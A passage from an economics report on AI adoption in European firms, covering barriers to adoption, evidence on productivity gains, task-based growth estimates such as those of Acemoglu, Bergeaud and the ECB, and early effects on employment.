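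This would bring the result closer to Eurostat's, in which about 70% of firms named a lack of expertise. Eurostat asks only firms that have considered AI but do not use it, and lets them name any number of reasons. The 70% therefore excludes firms that never saw a use for AI, and does not apply to all non-users or to European firms in general.

Firms complain most often about a lack of skills, but this does little to explain why AI use differs between countries. In the ECB survey, skills made up 27% of answers in Italy and Ireland, where the fewest firms use AI, and 24% in the countries where the most do. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, cites a survey of 750 American finance chiefs in which 36% also gave a lack of skilled labour as a reason for not adopting AI. The finding that training did not predict workers' use of AI suggests that many firms lack specialists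 who can connect AI to their systems more than they lack staff who can write a prompt.

Old systems are more of an obstacle for firms that are already trying to use AI. Firms in the countries with the most AI users cited incompatibility more often than average (23%), while firms no more than five years old cited it less often (12%). Concerns about data, which can include legal uncertainty, were also more common in large firms and reached 26% in computing and research firms. Firms that see no use for AI have no reason to worry about either problem, so these complaints may become more common as AI spreads.

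Financing also matters, though firms rarely say that AI costs too much. Ferrando and colleagues compared firms of similar size, industry and country and found that those using internal funds, chiefly retained earnings, were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference was 7.2 points for subsidised bank loans and 5.4 for ordinary ones. Among large firms, only the difference for internal funds was statistically significant. Banks may be reluctant to lend for software and training, which they can't repossess and sell. However, the survey asked how firms financed themselves in general, not how they paid for AI, and profitable firms may use more AI for other reasons. The analysis also leaves out venture capital.

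### Exposed jobs without AI

European workers whose jobs were suited to AI were much more likely to use it in 2024, but most still did not. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, whom the EU agency Eurofound interviewed face to face that year. It ranks occupations by exposure, based on how many of their jobs involved tasks that a language model could speed up. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

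Henseke compared people within the same occupation to find out what made the difference. Exposure to AI more often led to use among workers with higher education, those whose jobs involved solving problems and making difficult decisions, and those with a say in how their workplace was run. Workplace size and recent training had no clear effect once he considered all the factors together. In the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI, even after he adjusted for differences in their jobs.

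His results give individuals a larger role than those of Bick and colleagues, who emphasise employers. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the 2024 survey did not ask whether employers encouraged AI use. How much say workers have in running their workplace also depends on management. Chatbots were newer in 2024 and fewer employers had a policy on them, so individual workers may have mattered more then than they do now.

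### What executives believe about their rivals

A manager who thinks few competitors use AI has less reason to adopt it quickly. Baumann and colleagues tested this with an experiment inside the ECB's December 2025 survey. They asked senior executives what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then gave the actual shares, measured in an earlier round of the survey, to a randomly chosen half of the executives. Finally, they asked all the executives what share of their firms' investment would go to AI over the next 12 months.

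The 3,316 firms that answered all the key questions underestimated AI use among domestic rivals by an average of 14 percentage points, and among foreign rivals by 7 points. Firms that were told the true figures planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3% for the rest. Because the firms that were told were chosen at random, this difference is good evidence that the information changed their stated plans.

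Each informed firm received the domestic and foreign figures together, but the researchers could separate their effects statistically because firms had made different errors about the two groups. For example, a Dutch firm that had estimated correctly for foreign rivals but far too low for Dutch ones learned something new only about the Dutch. For each percentage point a firm added to its estimate of the share of domestic rivals that would invest, it raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.57 points. Changes in its view of foreign rivals had no statistically significant effect.

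Executives may see domestic firms as their real competitors, or as better evidence of what would work for them. The response was stronger in less concentrated home markets, which supports the competition explanation. But the experiment measured plans rather than spending. Executives gave their plans minutes after hearing about their rivals, when some may have wanted to sound up to date. *The Innovation Race*, by Cullen, Faia and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms, most of which also underestimated their rivals' use of AI and robots. According to UCLA Anderson Review, factories that learned they were behind in robotics later installed or upgraded robots.

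If firms mainly follow domestic rivals, differences between countries could sustain themselves, and publishing the true figures might widen them. The share of firms investing ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, while average guesses about domestic rivals ranged only from about 12% to 22%. Firms in the leading countries therefore underestimated their rivals the most, and would probably have the most reason to plan more investment if they learned the true figures.

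### The Nordic countries, the south and the east

Richer European countries generally have more firms that use AI, and the Nordic countries are near the top. Henseke's results suggest that income matters mainly through the way people work. An occupation's exposure to AI predicted its use most strongly in countries where many people spent most of their working time at a computer (correlation 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, the link was stronger where more workers received training and jobs involved more problem-solving. After accounting for these differences, output per worker explained almost nothing more. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. With only 35 countries, these correlations can't show which of the differences matters most.

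Training seems to matter more in comparisons between countries than in comparisons between individual workers. A country that trains its workforce widely may have more people who can adapt to any new tool, even if a particular course does little for the person who takes it. Employers also differ in how much they support AI use. In Italy, 70% of employees received no encouragement, tools or training for AI.

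The divide is less clear in how heavily firms use AI. In the ECB survey, 82% of Finnish firms used AI, but only around 35% made moderate or significant use of it, slightly below the euro area average of 38%. The share was 41% in Greece but only 22% in France. The Netherlands had the largest share of firms making significant use of AI, at 23%. Most Finnish firms already use AI but need to use it more, while nearly half of Italian firms do not use it at all. The survey does not cover Sweden and Denmark because they are outside the euro area.

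## What AI has done to productivity in European firms

Firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt AI, which makes its effect on productivity hard to measure. Ferrando and colleagues cite an executive survey that found AI more common in larger, more productive and better-paying firms. Suppose firms with AI produce 15% more per worker than firms without it, but would have produced 11% more even without AI. A simple comparison would put AI's effect at 15%, when it was really about 4%.

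Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who can use AI. In one experiment cited in the BIS speech, access to ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. But an experiment on one kind of task cannot show what happens to a whole firm. If employees spend a tenth of their week on such tasks, a 40% saving frees only 4% of their time, and the firm still has to find a use for that time.

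### Using American firms to measure AI's effect in Europe

The main European study of whole firms is *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the BIS and the EIB. They identified which firms used AI from the EIB's investment survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones, none of them in finance. They then matched the answers with company accounts in Orbis, a commercial database, to measure output per worker.

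To separate cause from effect, the researchers used an instrument, which is something that changes whether a firm adopts AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. A lottery that gave some firms free AI software would be an ideal instrument, even if some winners never installed the software, because any later difference in productivity between winners and losers could come only from AI or chance.

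No such lottery exists, so the researchers turned to the United States. They matched each EU firm with American firms in the same sector and size group, with similar innovation, investment, management practices and outside finance. They used the share of these American firms using AI as the instrument. American firms operate under different laws and policies, so the researchers argue that those firms' decisions to use AI reflect how useful it is to that type of firm, not conditions in Europe.

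A simplified example shows how this produces an estimate. Suppose that 40% of EU firms with keen American peers use AI, compared with 30% of EU firms whose peers are less keen. Suppose also that output per worker is 0.4% higher in the group with keen peers. If AI explains the whole of that difference, then

effect of AI = difference in output per worker / difference in AI use = 0.4% / 0.10 = 4%

Aldasoro and colleagues also found a 4% rise in labour productivity at firms that adopt AI. This is a rise in the level of productivity, so it does not mean that productivity at these firms grows 4% faster every year.

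The estimate depends on the assumption that American peers' adoption is linked to European productivity only through European firms' own use of AI. Shocks that hit an industry on both continents could violate this assumption. If world demand for microchips surges, American chipmakers have more money to spend on AI, and European chipmakers earn more per worker whether they use AI or not. Even a small shock can distort the estimate, because the calculation divides by a small difference in AI use. In the example, a shock that raised output per worker by 0.2% in the group with keen peers would add two percentage points to the estimate. The researchers control for country, sector and year, which removes lasting differences between industries and shocks that affect every firm at once. A boom in one industry in one year could still distort the estimate, unless they also controlled for each combination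 of sector and year.

Matching European firms with similar American ones creates another problem. A well-managed, innovative European firm gets well-managed, innovative American peers, which probably use more AI. The European firm's value on the instrument is then high partly because the firm is well managed, which is the kind of advantage the instrument was meant to exclude. In a column on the study, quoted by a reader of the technology news site Slashdot, the researchers report that the matched firms are almost identical on the main characteristics, but this similarity is the source of the problem. The estimate is sound only if the controls capture all the direct effects of these characteristics on productivity.

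Both problems would probably make the 4% estimate too high. The estimate is more reliable than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but less reliable than the result of a real lottery.

The study also uses the survey's broad category of "big data analytics and AI", so a supermarket that forecasts demand from its till records could count as a user. The yes-or-no question is a crude measure. Andres, Niebel and Sack (2024), in *Big Data and Firm-Level Productivity*, used official Dutch and German data and found that recording only whether a firm used big data analytics failed to capture the effect on labour productivity.

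The data span five years, according to *Economically significant*, heise online's news report on the study. Company accounts reach Orbis slowly. When Ferrando and colleagues matched their survey to the database, they stopped at 2022 because the figures from 2023 onwards were incomplete. Many of the accounts behind the 4% therefore probably date from before most firms had tried generative AI. The study's researchers warn that the result may not last.

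### Where the gain comes from

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening because employment did not fall at firms that adopted AI. This rules out the possibility that firms produced the same amount with fewer people. But TFP could also have risen while employment stayed the same, so the employment result alone does not show that capital explains the gain. If a 1% rise in capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of a per cent, as is commonly assumed, adopting firms would need roughly 12% more capital per worker to account for the whole 4%.

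*Europe's position in the global AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026), by three of the same researchers, compares firms before and after they adopted big data analytics or AI. They estimate that these technologies raised average growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 2019 and 2025 by 0.34 percentage points, or some 12% of all TFP gains. Together these figures imply total TFP growth of about 2.8%. If that is a yearly rate, it is far above the 1.1% a year by which EU output per hour has grown since 1995. If it is the total for six years, big data and AI added less than 0.06 points a year.

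Their use of turnover to measure output may be part of the problem, because turnover rises with prices unless researchers adjust for inflation. They also count only employees and fixed assets as inputs, so a firm that rents AI over the internet can appear to produce more without using more inputs.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. AI use was also higher among large firms, at 45%, than among firms with 10 to 49 employees, at 24%. One likely reason is that much of the cost is fixed. Connecting AI to a firm's accounts and cleaning up its customer records takes skilled work even in a small business, but a large one can spread that cost over more sales.

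Such spending, known as complementary investment, covers the training, data, software and reorganisation a firm needs before AI pays off. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that AI's effect rose by 5.9% for each additional percentage point that firms spent on training, and by 2.4% for each additional point spent on software and data. Read literally, the training figure would raise a gain of 4% to only about 4.2%. If it instead means 5.9 percentage points of productivity, the gain would be almost 10%. The study describes complementary investment as critical, which fits the larger number better.

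Under either reading, firms chose their own training budgets, and those that spend most on training may be better run in other ways. Still, the result is compatible with Bick and colleagues' finding that training did not predict whether workers used AI, because people can start using a chatbot without a course but may need one to get much out of it.

### Time saved by workers

Bick and colleagues asked workers who used generative AI how much time it had saved them in the past week. Averaged over all workers, with non-users counted as saving no time, the savings were 2.3% of working time in the United States and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the six European countries. If workers turned all of that time into output, AI would have raised American productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than European productivity. Since 1995, American productivity growth has exceeded the EU's by about that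 much every one or two years, on average.

Europeans trail Americans by less in time saved with AI than in time spent using it. Americans used it for 5.2% of their hours and saved 2.3%, or about 27 minutes per hour of use. Germans, French and Italians used it for less than a third as much of their time but saved at least 1.0%, or at least about 35 minutes per hour of use. These figures are rough. Light users probably turn to AI first for the tasks where it helps most. If so, each extra hour of use would save Europeans less time than earlier hours did, and matching American use would bring a smaller benefit than the difference in hours suggests.

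The ECB has published a higher estimate for Europe. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Since 48.8% of workers saved time with AI, the ECB put the saving at about 3.8% of all hours. More workers said they used AI in this survey than in Bick and colleagues' (52%, compared with 32%), and the typical user also reported saving more time. The ECB's calculation uses the median, but a small group reported very large savings, so the average reported saving was probably higher.

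However, workers' reports probably overstate AI's benefits. About 94% of users in the ECB survey said it saved them time, but people who found it wasted their time may have stopped using it and so no longer count as users. An employee may also not know how long a colleague spent correcting an AI-written report. The ECB adds, in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*, that saved time raises productivity only if workers use it to produce more and their employer can use the extra capacity.

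### Evidence from industries and firms' sales

If AI has made a large difference to productivity, it should show up in official statistics. Bick and colleagues compared labour productivity growth across industries in 29 European countries, adjusting for each country's overall performance and each industry's performance across Europe. For example, they compared Danish publishing with what one would expect given how Denmark and European publishing performed overall. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew by 2 to 5 percentage points more in total over periods ending in 2024.

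As a check, they repeated the analysis for 2015–2019, before AI use was common, and found only a small and statistically insignificant link, so productivity was not already growing faster in the industries that later used the most AI. The pattern is similar in American industries, where 10 points more AI use among workers went with 3.7 points of extra productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, compared with the trend before 2020.

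These effects look too large to come from AI alone. If 10% of an industry's firms adopt AI and each becomes 4% more productive, the industry's productivity rises by about 0.4%. A rise of 2 to 5% would require gains of 20 to 50% at each adopting firm, unless other firms also benefited or the adopters were much larger than average. More likely, some of the causation runs the other way. An industry that wins new business after 2019 has higher productivity and more money to spend on AI, and the check on earlier years cannot detect this. Bick and colleagues stress that their estimates are not causal.

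In the ECB's survey, however, firms that used AI did no better on productivity, on average, than firms that did not. Ferrando and colleagues classed a firm as having raised its productivity if its turnover rose while its staff numbers did not, or if turnover held steady while staff numbers fell. AI users were more likely to report an improvement only in information technology, communications and research, where occasional users did about as well as heavy ones.

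This does not contradict a gain of 4%. The measure covers three or six months and records only the direction of change, so it could easily miss a gain that builds up over several years. It also leaves out firms whose turnover and staff both increased, because their answers do not show which grew faster. If AI helps firms expand, some of its biggest successes will be among those firms.

Two other studies looked at which uses of AI are linked to higher productivity. In the paper for the chambers of commerce, Colajanni found that higher AI use in European countries was associated with higher labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, and most visible in marketing and sales. Studies that compare many technologies should be read with some caution, because with eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one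 false positive about a third of the time.

But Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and firm level productivity*, found something similar with a different method. They compared Irish firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, from 2013 to 2024. On average, the gains were small, slow to arrive and short-lived. They were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security, or to automate workflows. The two studies agree on marketing and process automation, so either result is less likely to be due to chance.

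### The productivity J-curve

AI may lower a firm's productivity before raising it. Take a firm with 100 employees who each produce €80,000 a year. Five of them spend a year cleaning data, testing software and retraining their colleagues. Output falls from €8 million to €7.6 million, so output per worker drops by 5%. The next year the five return to their normal work, and AI makes all 100 employees 4% more productive. The firm now produces an extra €320,000 a year and recovers the lost €400,000 in 15 months. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because, on a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point.

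Part of the dip comes from the way statisticians measure output. Cleaned data and trained staff are as much an investment as a new machine, but official statistics mostly do not count them as part of a firm's output. When these investments later increase sales, the extra sales count as output but the earlier preparation does not count as capital, so TFP seems to grow faster than it does.

McElheran et al. (2025) provide evidence of such curves in manufacturing. They conclude that AI's economic impact may disappoint at first, particularly where older, established firms dominate. This could matter a lot in Europe, where many leading industrial companies are decades old.

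The European evidence fits the J-curve only in part. Siedschlag and Duran found a delay in Ireland, as the J-curve predicts, but the gains then faded on average instead of growing. Aldasoro and colleagues found a short-run rise in productivity, with no initial dip on average, but many of their firms may have adopted data analytics years earlier and already be past the low point. Among technology and research firms in the ECB survey, only heavy users of AI were significantly more likely than non-users to expect higher productivity in the next three months. That would make sense if they had already reorganised, but it is a forecast by the firms most committed to AI.

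For the period these studies cover, the evidence better supports the simpler explanation that the average gain has been small because most firms have used AI for a few tasks and changed little else. A J-curve can account for almost any disappointing result by placing the benefits in the future, so accepting it requires proof that the same firms improve later. Irish firms with specific uses for AI had larger gains, which suggests that the average understates what AI can do for a firm with a clear purpose for it.

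### How much of the evidence predates AI agents

Very little of this research captures current AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| Evidence | Period | AI covered |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Five years of survey data | Big data analytics and AI |
| Siedschlag and Duran | 2013–2024 | Several kinds, including process automation |
| Bick and colleagues, European industries | 2019–2024 | Eurostat's list of technologies |
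| Colajanni | 2021–2025 | Several kinds, including image recognition |
| Ferrando and colleagues | December 2025 | Predictive and generative tools, process automation |
| Bick and colleagues, workers | Early 2026 | Generative AI |
| ECB survey of workers | 2026 | AI used at work |

The newest figures are workers' own estimates of time saved, and the studies that use company accounts are the oldest. The ECB's 3.8% is higher than the savings Bick and colleagues found in early 2026, but the surveys differ too much for this to show that newer tools save more time. Agents could bring larger gains by taking over whole tasks that workers now do with a chatbot's help. They could also deepen the initial dip in productivity, because firms have to reorganise more of their work to hand it over to them. Company accounts will take years to show how agents affect productivity. If Orbis data arrive as slowly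 as they did for Ferrando and colleagues, the figures for 2026 will not be complete until about 2029 or 2030.

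## Estimates of what AI could add to European growth

Economists forecast AI's effect on the whole economy by adding up its effects on individual tasks. Their results range from less than 0.1 to more than 3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Most of the low and middle estimates come from the same formula and differ because economists use different inputs.

### The task-based formula

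Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the formula on Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, if one part of an economy becomes slightly more efficient, TFP rises by that gain multiplied by the part's weight in the economy. If a country's accountants produce 2% of GDP and become 10% more efficient, TFP rises by about 0.2%. For AI, the calculation is

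gain in TFP ≈ exposure × adoption × cost saving

Exposure is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. Adoption here means the share of those tasks in which firms use AI because it costs less than the labour it saves. This is not the same as the share of firms or workers who use AI. The cost saving is the average fall in the total cost of the tasks. AI mostly saves labour, and firms still have to pay for their buildings and machines, so economists split this term in two:

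cost saving = labour saving × labour share

The labour share is the part of GDP that goes to workers. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, applied the formula to the euro area, with exposure of 43%, adoption of 40%, a labour saving of 35% and a labour share of 48%:

0.43 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.029

Of every €100 of GDP, €43 comes from exposed tasks, including €17.20 from tasks where AI is worth using. Workers receive about €8.26 of that €17.20, and AI saves 35% of their pay, or €2.89. This is a gain of 2.9% over ten years, or 0.29 percentage points a year.

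Only one of these inputs, the labour share, comes from official statistics. To estimate exposure, Bergeaud scored occupations by how closely AI's abilities match those the work requires, and counted every occupation with an above-average score as exposed. For the labour saving, he raised Acemoglu's figure of 27%, which came from experiments, to 35% because one experiment found that workers gained more from AI as they got used to it.

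His 40% adoption figure is less clear. He describes it as the share of exposed occupations in which many tasks are hard to automate, but then adoption would be 60% and the total gain would rise to 4.3%. The description may be a mistake, because he also notes that 40% is close to another study's projection of how much automation would pay for itself. His results range from 1.3% to 4.5% when he uses lower and higher values for the inputs.

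### Why the results differ so much

Acemoglu's own estimate for the United States is far lower, at no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Haskel (2025), in slides for an ECB conference, sets out his inputs as exposure of 20%, adoption of 23%, a labour saving of 27% and a labour share of about half. These rounded figures give 0.62%, and a labour share of 53% would give 0.66%. (Bergeaud cites 0.71%, from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper.)

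Acemoglu's calculation differs most from Bergeaud's in its measure of exposure. Acemoglu used a measure of the tasks that language models could speed up substantially, while Bergeaud's covers AI of all kinds. Acemoglu's weakest input is the 23% adoption figure, which comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Computer vision can require expensive custom development, unlike a chatbot that drafts letters.

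Bergeaud's result also depends on how he measures exposure. When he instead used the language model GPT-4 to rate 16,937 tasks, exposure rose to 52%. With this number, the formula gives 3.5% rather than 2.9%. Bergeaud, González-Torres Fernández and colleagues (2025) published the same 3.5% figure a year later in *AI can boost productivity*, a post on the ECB's blog. They mention only that it builds on his earlier paper, but the match suggests that they switched to the higher exposure.

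Aghion and Bunel (2024) also used Acemoglu's method, but their median estimate is 0.68 points of TFP a year, about ten times his. Because the method multiplies its inputs, smaller differences in each can produce this gap. For example, the estimate would be 10.2 times as high if exposure were three times what Acemoglu assumed (about 60%), adoption twice as high (about 46%) and the labour saving 1.7 times as high (about 46%). All three values are high but defensible, since some measures of exposure reach 60% of GDP in certain countries, and one experiment found a 56% gain for programmers.

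### The ECB's adoption scenarios

In his March 2026 speech, Lane presented ECB staff scenarios with different levels of AI exposure and adoption. Exposure starts at 40% or 50% of GDP and, in some scenarios, rises by ten percentage points over the decade. On the slow path, which staff modelled on earlier technologies, adoption reaches 40% of employees after ten years. On the fast path, which follows the spread of AI since ChatGPT's release, it reaches 26% after two years and 40% after three, then rises more slowly. In every scenario, AI raises productivity in exposed tasks by 40%.

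Slow adoption would add around 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and fast adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 points. Canepa's Reuters report, *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years*, puts the total gain at 1.5 points or more with slow adoption and more than 4 points with fast adoption. The 4% in the headline is a total for the decade.

These results are lower than the stated inputs imply. For slow adoption, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 gives 6.4% over ten years, about three times the ECB's result. Neither the chart's notes nor the footnotes in Lane's published text explain the difference. One footnote cites Acemoglu's paper, so the staff probably also multiplied by the labour share. With Bergeaud's 48%, the gain falls to 3.1%, still above the ECB's result.

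Either of two further steps could explain the rest. The staff may have used the time saved per task as the labour saving. Workers who produce 40% more per hour spend 29% less time on each task (1 − 1/1.4), and using 29% gives 2.2%. Or the staff may have used average adoption over the decade. If adoption rises steadily from zero to 40%, the average is 20%, which gives 1.5%, the same as the lower total in the Reuters report. But productivity in year ten depends on adoption in year ten, so averaging would understate the gain by about half. The published material does not show which of these steps, if either, the staff took.

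The share of euro area workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail, passing the slow path's year-ten level in 2025. But the formula uses the share of exposed tasks, not of users. According to Bick and colleagues, British, Swedish and Dutch workers spent 2.6% of their hours using generative AI. If 43% of work is exposed, that is only about 6% of their exposed working time. What people do with AI could therefore still grow slowly, even though the number of users has grown quickly.

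The scenarios also give a rough idea of how much slow adoption could hold Europe back relative to the United States. If both economies were equally exposed to AI, but the United States followed the fast path and Europe the slow one, American TFP would grow 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year faster. This would add noticeably to the existing gap in productivity growth, which has averaged 0.7 points a year since 1995, but on these estimates slower adoption would not be the largest part of the gap.

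### Richer and poorer European countries

A 2025 study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, applies Acemoglu's approach to 31 European countries. It estimates that TFP would rise by about 1% in total over five years, or 0.2 percentage points a year, before any losses from regulation. This is close to the ECB's result for slow adoption.

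Richer countries gain more in the IMF's calculation. A larger share of their people work in finance, business services and other office jobs with many exposed tasks. Their wages are also higher, so AI saves money on more of those tasks. An AI system that costs €20 for each hour of work it saves is worth using for a firm that pays €45 an hour for labour, but not for one that pays €12. At €5, it would be worth using for both, so this disadvantage for poorer countries should shrink as AI gets cheaper, though their smaller share of office work will take longer to change.

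Some countries may lack the infrastructure, skills or institutions to use AI well. To account for this, Bergeaud and colleagues adjusted their estimate of 3.5 points over ten years with an IMF index of how prepared countries are for AI and a United Nations index of productive capacity. Either index alone lowers the euro area's gain to about 3.1 points, and both together lower it to 2.9. The choice between Bergeaud's two measures of exposure changes the estimate by at least as much.

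### Comparing the estimates

The OECD's estimate looks much higher than most of the others partly because it measures labour productivity growth rather than TFP growth. The OECD projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries with high exposure and widespread adoption, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. When TFP rises, new equipment and software earn a better return, so firms invest more and capital per worker rises too. If a 1% rise in capital per worker raises output per worker by a third of a per cent, labour productivity eventually rises by about 1.5 times the gain in TFP.

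This conversion fits the OECD's work fairly well. *Miracle or Myth?*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, combines gains in individual tasks with a model of how industries supply each other, so that cheaper software, for example, also lowers costs for banks and carmakers. A later version puts the gain at 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP a year, according to its abstract, reprinted in *奇跡か伝説か?* on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025). Multiplied by 1.5, this is 0.45 to 1.35 points of labour productivity, almost the same as the OECD's range. Bergeaud's 0.29 points of TFP would become about 0.4 points of labour productivity.

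| Estimate | Region | Measure | Horizon | Total gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | TFP | 10 years | Up to 0.66% | 0.07 |
| IMF study | 31 European countries | TFP | 5 years | About 1% | 0.2 |
| ECB staff, slow adoption | Euro area | TFP | 10 years | About 2% | 0.2 |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | TFP | 10 years | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| ECB staff, fast adoption | Euro area | TFP | 10 years | 3–4% | 0.3–0.4 |
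| Bergeaud and colleagues | Euro area | TFP | 10 years | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Not specific to Europe | TFP | 10 years | About 7% | 0.68 |
| OECD | Highly exposed countries, such as the US and UK | Labour productivity | 10 years | About 4–14% | 0.4–1.3 |

Estimates in different rows can't be used to compare regions. Bergeaud's estimate for the euro area is four times Acemoglu's for the United States because the two make different assumptions about AI. With the same assumptions, the United States would probably gain more, because its firms and workers use AI more heavily.

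The highest estimates come from outside this group. In 2023, Goldman Sachs projected that AI would raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade if firms adopted it widely. The consultancy McKinsey estimated up to 3.4 points a year through 2040, but that figure also includes other kinds of automation.

The table's estimates for the euro area are modest but not trivial. An extra 0.4 percentage points a year would raise the EU's long-run growth in output per hour by more than a third. That would still be less than the boost the United States got from computers and the internet, which Bergeaud, citing Aghion and Bouverot, puts at 0.8 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

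### New products, faster research and newer models

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. It includes the time a hospital saves by using AI to write discharge letters, but not the benefit of curing patients with a drug that researchers could not have found without AI. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for claiming to assess AI's effect on the whole economy while leaving out the most important ways AI could affect it. According to Bergeaud, Acemoglu expects these other effects to be small over the next ten years.

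Bergeaud accepts that his estimate leaves out the effect of faster research, which could be significant. He draws on a theory in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and 100 ideas can form 4,950, so the possible combinations grow much faster than the number of researchers who can examine them. AI could quickly discard useless combinations and find promising ones in fields a researcher would not think to search.

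How much this omission matters for Europe depends on how Europeans use AI. Speakers at the ECB's annual forum in June 2026 warned that Europe might use it mainly to make existing processes more efficient, according to BTA's *Artificial Intelligence Will Test Europe's Ability to Boost Productivity* (2026). If they are right, the formula covers most of Europe's gain and a smaller share of America's.

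The labour savings in these estimates are also out of date, because they come from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants. In one, 5,000 customer support workers resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. None of the experiments tested an AI agent that could take over a whole task. Bergeaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that current estimates were based on the AI of the day, which could do only a limited set of tasks, and that the gains could multiply if AI became able to do any task.

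Workers' reports of time saved offer a rough check on Bergeaud's estimate. The ECB survey put the saving at 3.8% of working hours. If workers turned all of that time into output, TFP would rise by 1.8% (3.8% multiplied by a labour share of 48%), which is more than 60% of the gain Bergeaud expected over ten years. On the same assumption, Bick and colleagues' lower figures of 1.0% to 1.8% of hours imply a gain of only 0.5% to 0.9%, or about a sixth to a third of his ten-year total, a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. The ECB's figure suggests that his estimate is far too low, while those of Bick and colleagues are compatible with it.

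The time saved also depends heavily on the kind of task. In the ECB survey, people who used AI to write or correct code saved almost eight hours a week, against a median of three for all users, but only about 8% of workers used it for this. As agents bring similar savings to other office work, both the labour saving and adoption should rise. With exposure of 52%, adoption of 60% and a labour saving of 50%, the formula gives 7.5% over ten years, or 0.75 points a year. Nobody has measured these values across a whole economy, but they are not extreme for current AI. The estimates of around 0.3 points therefore look low if Europe adopts AI widely, though they may prove about right if most firms keep using it lightly.

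### The weakest link

Even much better AI might add less to growth than its abilities suggest, because most work combines tasks AI can do with tasks it can't, and the tasks that are hardest to automate limit total output. Economists call this the weakest-link constraint, and Lane cites recent work on it by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

An engineer might work 40 hours a week, spending 16 on calculations and reports that AI can do and 24 on site visits and meetings. AI that doubles the speed of the desk work saves 8 hours. Doubling the speed again saves another 4, and a third doubling saves only 2. Even if the desk work took no time, the rest would take 24 hours, so the engineer's output could rise by at most two-thirds (40/24 = 1.67).

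The same limit applies to Bergeaud's calculation. If AI did its share of the tasks instantly and for free, the labour saving would be 100%, and the formula would give

0.43 × 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.48 = 0.083

This is 8.3% over ten years, less than three times his central estimate. Faster and cheaper AI cannot by itself raise the gain further, because that would require AI to spread to more tasks.

The constraint is also a partial answer to the objection about research. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, four to find the compound and eight to test it in patients. If AI made the search instant, development would still take eight years, and the same laboratories could bring drugs to market at most 1.5 times as fast. Research that needs little physical testing, such as mathematics or software, is less limited in this way.

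But the limit depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI can do a share s of the work, output per hour can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its starting level. That is 1.67 times for a share of 40%, 5 times for 80% and 20 times for 95%. The weakest-link argument therefore supports modest estimates only while AI cannot do a large part of the work. In the most optimistic scenarios that Lane describes, AI transforms office work, AI-powered robots transform physical work, and computing power generates most of the economy's value.

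## Effects on jobs, hiring and wages in Europe

The IMF estimates that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Roughly half of these could benefit and the other half risk displacement, according to figures Lane cites. The changes recorded in Europe so far are much smaller, except perhaps among the young.

### How AI changes the number of people a firm needs

AI reduces a firm's need for labour when it takes over tasks, such as answering routine emails. But it also lowers the firm's costs, and if the firm then cuts its prices, it sells more and needs people to produce the extra output. AI also creates work, because someone has to connect it to the firm's other systems and check what it produces.

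Take a translation agency with 100 employees, where AI cuts the labour needed per page by 10%. If wages are half of the agency's costs, its costs fall by 5%, and competition may force it to cut prices by as much. If sales then rise by 5%, it needs

100 × 0.90 × 1.05 = 94.5 employees

To keep all 100, it would have to sell 11% more (1/0.90 = 1.11), more than twice its percentage price cut. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* also treats how demand responds to lower prices as one of the factors that determine what happens to exposed jobs, along with whether trust, accountability or regulation still requires a human.

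A single translation agency can reach 11% more easily than the whole industry can, because it can take customers from its rivals, which may then cut jobs. Employment can therefore hold steady or grow at firms that use AI while it falls across the industry, and a study of only those firms would miss the losses.

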